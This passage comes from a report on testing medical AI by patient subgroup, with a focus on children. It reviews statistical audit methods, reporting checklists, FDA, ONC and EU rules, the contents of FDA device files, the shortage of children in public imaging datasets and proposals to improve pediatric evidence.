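Simulations can show how often a method finds a gap that exists and how often it reports one that doesn't, but not how large gaps are in real patients or which groups have them. In KAISEN, income, insurance and neighborhood deprivation produced the largest gaps because Roy and colleagues built the simulated population around a socioeconomic gradient. Real records also have errors that the simulation leaves out, such as missing race data. A hospital has good reason to be cautious about a method that fails on clean simulated data, but a method that succeeds still needs further testing.

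Lotfinia and colleagues used a more realistic design. They kept the real X-rays and model scores but shuffled the recorded race among patients 100 times, so that any gap between groups was due to chance. A sound test at the 5% level should then give a significant result about 5% of the time. They found a significant difference in false positive rates in 52% of cases when they treated every X-ray as independent, and in 5% when they resampled whole patients.

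They then created a real weakness by adding random noise to the scores of the smallest shuffled group. The test that resampled patients detected it 64% of the time when the typical AUROC gap was 0.08, but only 25% of the time when the typical gap was 0.04, even though the test data included about 15,000 patients with a recorded race.

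## What regulators and guidelines ask for, and what device files and datasets contain

Many guidelines recommend that developers of clinical AI report results by subgroup, but few laws or regulations require it. In the United States, the most detailed recommendations are still in draft, and the government has proposed repealing the main rule that makes developers disclose how they tested a predictive tool. The public files of devices on sale contain little about children, who are also rare in the public image datasets that researchers use.

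### Reporting guidelines for papers

TRIPOD+AI (2024) is a checklist for papers about models that predict a diagnosis or a future event. It asks for performance with confidence intervals, including for important subgroups such as sociodemographic ones. It also asks for the care setting the data came from and whether the outcome was assessed in the same way across groups. STARD-AI (2025) covers studies that compare an AI's answer with a reference test, such as an expert's reading. It adds items on the data and on bias and fairness to an older checklist for diagnostic tests, which already included confidence intervals.

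Both checklists are advisory. A journal can make authors submit a completed one, but neither requires researchers to include any particular patients. A study of adults on hospital wards can meet every item without reporting any results for children or outpatients.

### The FDA's draft guidance

The FDA's most detailed recommendations on subgroup results are in its draft guidance *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Device Software Functions*, published on January 7, 2025. The agency put the final version on its B-list for fiscal 2026, which meant it would publish the document if resources permitted. It has since made the document one of its top priorities for fiscal 2027 (Taylor, 2026, *FDA to prioritize guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*), but the guidance was still a draft in October 2026. Even a final version would not be binding, because "should" in FDA guidance means recommended,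 not required.

The draft recommends that companies plan their subgroup analyses before the study, generally including age, sex, race, ethnicity, disease characteristics, hospital site and recording equipment. Care setting is not on the list, although a company could include it under "conditions for use". A passage about whether the data represent the intended patients gives intensive care as an example of an environment where staff record data. The passage also recommends reporting results for each characteristic the company has identified as relevant, so a company that does not consider intensive care relevant could follow the draft without reporting results for it.

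The number of patients the draft recommends depends on what the company claims. If the company makes a specific claim about performance in children, the study should include enough children to support it statistically. Otherwise the draft recommends only "reasonable numbers" in each subgroup. A study can therefore include children and still not show whether the model works for them, as in the earlier example with 20 sick children.

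The draft's statistical recommendations match much of the audit practice described earlier. The main results should have 95% confidence intervals, calculated in a way that accounts for patients with several records, for example by bootstrap. If the software rejects poor-quality recordings, the company should also compute results as if the model had failed on all of them, as in the earlier calculation for the heart-tracing software that Carter and colleagues tested.

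The draft also warns that telling users about a serious weakness of the software in some patients may not be enough to control the risk. For example, a label warning about infants might not be enough if the software often fails in infants and emergency staff are likely to use it on them anyway.

Outsiders would see only part of this information. For the public summary, the draft lists the demographic makeup of the training and test data, but not results by subgroup. A company can include those results in an optional model card, a short standard description of a model.

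Companies may also have no plan for detecting problems after release. Most AI devices reach the market through the 510(k) route, in which a company shows that its product is substantially equivalent to one already on sale. This route accounted for 97.2% of the applications covered by Contemporary Pediatrics' *Pediatric AI devices remain rare, face longer FDA review* (2026). The FDA generally does not require a plan for monitoring the performance of such devices. If a hospital started using an adult tool on children, the manufacturer might never learn how well it worked.

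### Rules with legal force

In the United States, the Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC) certifies the software that hospitals use for health records. A rule it adopted in January 2024 added requirements for decision support (ONC, 2024). According to Covington's *HHS Proposes Changes to the Health IT Certification Program* (2026), developers who supply a predictive tool as part of certified software must give users detailed information about it. This includes the demographic makeup of the training data, how relevant those data are to the setting where staff will use the tool, and measures of validity and fairness. The rule does not set age bands or require confidence intervals.

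The government now wants to drop these "model card" requirements through ONC's *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability* rule (HTI-5), which was still a proposal in August 2026. If ONC adopts it, the requirements would end on the day the final rule appears, according to Holland & Knight (2026). The agency's reasons are a lack of demonstrated clinical usefulness and the White House's policy of deregulating AI, according to Reed Smith's *HTI-5 proposal signals health IT deregulation and FHIR-first interoperability*. The lack of demonstrated usefulness is weak evidence that disclosure does not help, because the requirements had applied for only about a year when ONC proposed to remove them.

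A second American rule comes from Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act, which bars health programs that receive federal money from discriminating by race, color, national origin, sex, age or disability. A 2024 regulation extended this to tools that support decisions about care. Since May 2025, hospitals and other providers have had to make reasonable efforts to find tools that use any of these traits as inputs and to reduce the risk of discrimination from those tools.

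Hospitals carrying out the required search would miss some of the models most likely to fail in children. An X-ray model trained on adults may not use age as an input, so a hospital looking for tools that use age would not find it. The general ban on discrimination still covers such a model, but the regulation does not require anyone to measure its performance by age.

The European Union's AI Act treats AI as high-risk if it is part of a medical device that needs approval from an outside body. Developers must use data suited to the people and setting the system is intended for. The technical documentation must give the system's accuracy for specific groups of intended patients, and the instructions for use must include performance by group where appropriate. Developers must also consider whether the system could harm people under 18. The Act does not require confidence intervals, so a developer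 could report a single figure based on 20 children.

These duties do not yet apply to medical devices. The Act as adopted would apply them from August 2, 2027, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying this to August 2, 2028 at the latest.

| Document | Force | Age | Care setting | Confidence intervals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TRIPOD+AI | advice to authors | within sociodemographic groups | authors describe it | yes, also for subgroups |
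| STARD-AI | advice to authors | within bias and fairness | authors describe it | yes |
| FDA draft | advice, not final | named as a subgroup | indirectly | yes, for main results |
| ONC rule | binding, repeal proposed | within demographic makeup | relevance of training data | no |
| Section 1557 regulation | binding from May 2025 | named | no | no |
| EU AI Act | binding, not yet applied to devices | under-18s named | data must suit the setting | no |

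### What device files contain

When the FDA authorizes a device, it usually publishes a summary of the evidence. Brewster, Bourgeois and colleagues (2024) reviewed these documents for 876 AI devices on the FDA's list as of March 2024. According to Boston Children's Hospital's *AI-enabled medical devices are burgeoning, but many haven't been tested in children*, the labels of 33% were specific to adults, 50% made no reference to children, and 17%, or 149 devices, were explicitly for use in children. The 149 divide as follows:

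| Evidence in the public documents | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Data from children | 28 | 19% |
| Data from adults only | 22 | 15% |
| No information on whether the company studied children | 99 | 66% |

The 22 devices in the middle row are the clearest problem, because companies sell them for use in children based on adult results. The 99 in the last row are harder to interpret, since a company may have tested children without the public summary mentioning it. Based on the review, the share of the 149 devices with pediatric data could be anywhere from 19%, if companies tested none of these 99 on children, to 85%, if they tested all of them.

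A device without pediatric data may still work well in children. Ha and colleagues found that a thyroid product was about as accurate in adolescents as in adults. But without testing, nobody knows whether a product will perform similarly across ages, as this one did, or much worse in younger patients, as the chest X-ray tools did in infants.

Even the 28 devices with pediatric data may lack a separate result for children. Including children in the training data does not show how well a model works for them, and neither does a single test result for all ages.

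#### Labels without ages

Zapotoczny and colleagues (2026) examined a slightly larger set of 952 submissions and focused on the statement of intended use, which defines the patients a device is for. They used a program based on an OpenAI model to extract the wording about age, and people checked the output. They counted patients aged 0 to 17 as pediatric and those aged 18 to 21 as young adults, but the FDA's device guidance counts both groups as pediatric.

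*Study: AI-enabled pediatric medical devices rare* (Craven, 2026) describes a study that found 42 submissions (4.4%) with a specific pediatric indication, 102 (10.7%) with a label covering all ages and 565 (59.3%) with no age given. Brewster and colleagues reported a pediatric share of 17%. Most of the difference seems to depend on whether a label for all ages counts as a label for children, since the pediatric and all-ages labels together make up 15.1%.

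Labels that mention age are often vague. Contemporary Pediatrics reports that of the roughly 383 labels with any age information, about 58% used only descriptive words for broad ranges, and 22 labels used only numbers. Among devices for patients under 22, only 12.9% followed the age bands that the FDA recommends, so a doctor often can't tell whether a pediatric label includes newborns.

Only five AI devices made exclusively for children reached the market between 2020 and 2024, according to Carey in *Physicians prod U.S. FDA for pediatric AI regulatory carveout*. The first was Medo Aria, which helps radiologists evaluate hip ultrasound images.

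The median review took 162 days for devices with a pediatric label and 134 days for others, a difference that barely reached statistical significance. The summaries mentioned a registered clinical trial for 14.3% of the pediatric devices and 2.2% of the others. Zapotoczny and colleagues think the FDA may expect more evidence for pediatric devices, although the law sets no separate standard for them. The trial figures support this only weakly, because the 14.3% is six of 42 devices, with a confidence interval from about 7% to 28%. The longer reviews could also be partly explained if more of the pediatric devices went through the FDA's De Novo route for new kinds of device, where the median review takes 264 days.

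#### Patients and outcomes in the evidence

A label describes the patients a device is for, but the evidence may not describe the patients in the company's study. *A scoping review of reporting gaps in FDA-approved AI medical devices* (Muralidharan and colleagues, 2024), cited in the preprint *Lack of children in public medical imaging data*, found no report of the study patients' ages for 81.6% of the 692 devices it examined. For those devices, an outsider cannot check whether the study patients were similar in age to those on the label.

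The largest and most recent review, Lunde (2026), also covers evidence from after authorization. Lunde searched trial registries and medical journals for all 1,357 AI devices that the FDA had authorized by December 5, 2025. Only 34 of them (2.5%) were linked to a registered prospective trial, and only three had trials that measured outcomes important to patients, such as deaths or readmissions. Lunde describes the studies as mostly observational, with small, uniform patient groups, limited subgroup analyses and frequent exclusion of vulnerable people.

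The two reviews give similar figures for trials. Zapotoczny and colleagues' percentages imply that about 26 of 952 devices (2.7%) had a registered trial. But the lack of a registered trial is a poor sign of how carefully a company tested a device, because many companies measure accuracy on stored images and don't need to register such studies. Lunde's figures show more clearly how rarely anyone has checked whether these devices help patients.

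### Children in public image collections

Researchers often train and test models on public image datasets. The preprint *Lack of children in public medical imaging data* reported that 37 of 46 papers at a medical imaging conference in 2023 and 2024 used public data. Only one of the 46 directly concerned children, and 39 did not report the patients' ages.

The same team counted the children in these collections in the 2025 preprint and in the version published in *Nature Health* in April 2026. The table combines the preprint's figures with those AuntMinnie and Cincinnati Children's give for the published version.

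| | Preprint, 2025 | Published version, 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Collections reviewed | 180 | 203 |
| Collections with usable ages | 117 | 135 |
| Patients in those collections | 489,743 | 512,608 |
| Children among them | 4,558 (0.9%) | 6,026 (1.2%) |
| Collections of children only | 6 | 5 |
| Adult images per child's image: X-ray | 47 | 128 |
| Adult images per child's image: CT | 302 | 317 |
| Adult images per child's image: MRI | 295 | 298 |
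| Adult images per child's image: ultrasound | 6 | 6 |

For comparison, children accounted for 4% of all imaging examinations in seven American health systems in 2016. That figure counts examinations, while the preprint's counts patients. If adults have more scans per person than children, children make up more than 4% of patients scanned, and the shortfall is larger than it looks. Collections of cancer patients, who are mostly adults, do not explain the shortfall, because children made up only 1.1% of patients in the preprint even without them.

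Erdman and colleagues excluded the many pediatric cancer collections that require permission to download from their count, and they may have missed others. Collections that don't list patients' ages could also contain children. The count is weaker evidence about commercial products, because companies can train on private data from hospitals.

A single collection often supplies most of the children for one type of scan. In the preprint, a bone-age estimation challenge supplied 70% of the children's X-rays. Without it, the preprint would have had about 157 adult X-rays for each child's X-ray instead of 47. The large change in that ratio between the two versions could therefore come from including or excluding very few collections.

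Ultrasound has the best ratio, but all of the children's ultrasound images in the preprint came from the heart videos that Reddy and colleagues used, which don't help in testing a thyroid tool. Of the children's MRI images, 77% came from a collection on brain injury in newborns. An auditor therefore needs to know which organs and diseases the children's images show, as well as the number of images.

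#### Why missing ages stop an audit

About a third of the 203 collections have no information on patients' ages, so an auditor cannot separate the children in them from the adults. Suppose a test set contains 1,000 patients with a condition, and a model detects 900 of them. Forty of the patients are children, but nobody recorded which ones. The model's overall sensitivity is 90%, and its sensitivity in adults must be between about 90% and 94%. Its sensitivity in children could be anywhere from 0% to 100%, because it may have missed all 40 or detected all 40. A larger test set with the same share of children would not narrow the range for children.

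An auditor can instead compare an adult dataset with a separate pediatric one, as in the experiment on enlarged hearts, but differences between hospitals then mix with the effect of age.

Patients' ages are sometimes lost when researchers reuse data. Of the 180 collections in the preprint, 16 repackaged images from earlier ones. Eight of these drew on collections that included ages, and all eight left the ages out. Erdman and colleagues also examined the data behind MedSAM, a general model for outlining structures in medical images, and estimated that 14 of the 8,508 patients were children. MedSAM's developers had combined 26 public collections into almost 1.6 million pairs of images and outlines, with no information on the spread of ages.

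Keeping the ages would have taken little effort, since the original collections already contained them. Hospital records usually include age too, so a hospital that tests a product on its own patients can compare results by age even if the manufacturer never published that comparison.

### The cost of pediatric data

Companies' usual defense is that pediatric data are scarce and expensive. Florence Bourgeois, one of the researchers behind the review of 876 devices, told Boston Children's Hospital that children are a small share of the population and tend to be healthier than adults, which limits the market. Studies in children also cost more and involve more paperwork. *Current challenges for global equity related to the implementation of artificial intelligence* also cites limited research funding, stricter consent requirements and privacy concerns. According to *Current State and Future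 of Artificial Intelligence in Pediatric Interventional Radiology*, the shortage is worse within narrow subgroups.

This defense is stronger for rarer conditions. By the formula used earlier, estimating an AUROC of 0.80 to within 0.03 takes roughly 300 to 330 children with the condition. In Agarwal and colleagues' study of a chest X-ray tool, about a fifth of the children had a finding, so a test at that rate would need around 1,600 X-rays. One hospital could collect that many from its archive. Sepsis occurred in 0.28% of visits to the pediatric emergency departments described earlier, so a test there would need about 109,000 visits. For a rare disease in newborns, a company may never find enough patients.

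Several groups want regulators to change the incentives. Zapotoczny and colleagues propose standard age labels and a single definition of "pediatric" across the FDA. Companies that sell a device for all ages would be required or strongly encouraged to report its performance in children, or at least have to justify leaving it out. Carey lists these proposals, which also include public investment in shared pediatric datasets. Where pediatric data are limited before release, companies could agree in advance on how they will update a model and collect more evidence, then extend the label to children.

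Congress has required and rewarded testing of drugs in children, and radiologists at Cincinnati Children's want it to treat AI devices more like drugs. They argue in Health Imaging's *Radiologists want 'immediate' action to ensure AI is safe* that public documents should at least state the ages a device is for. *Artificial Intelligence for Diagnosis, Risk Stratification, and Prognosis of Neuroblastoma* reports that radiology societies from several regions have issued an advisory joint statement calling for pediatric safety ratings, diverse pediatric data and monitoring after release. A 2026 narrative review covered by AuntMinnieEurope recommends evaluation by age group and shared registries.

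In an editorial that Craven quotes, R. Brandon Hunter, a pediatric intensive care doctor in Houston, and colleagues warn that labeling rules could backfire. They argue that a company faced with a longer review, higher standards of evidence and a small market may label its device "not indicated for pediatric use". Children would then lose access to products that might have helped them. They would therefore combine disclosure rules with simpler validation, smaller required samples, wider use of routine hospital data and financial incentives like those for drugs that treat rare diseases.

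Their objection is stronger against requiring new pediatric studies than against requiring companies to publish what they already know. A company that has tested its product on children can publish how many it tested, their ages and the results at little cost. If it has not, a label that excludes children at least tells doctors that they would be using the product without pediatric evidence. Doctors may still use it on children when no alternative exists, so a label alone would not protect those children.
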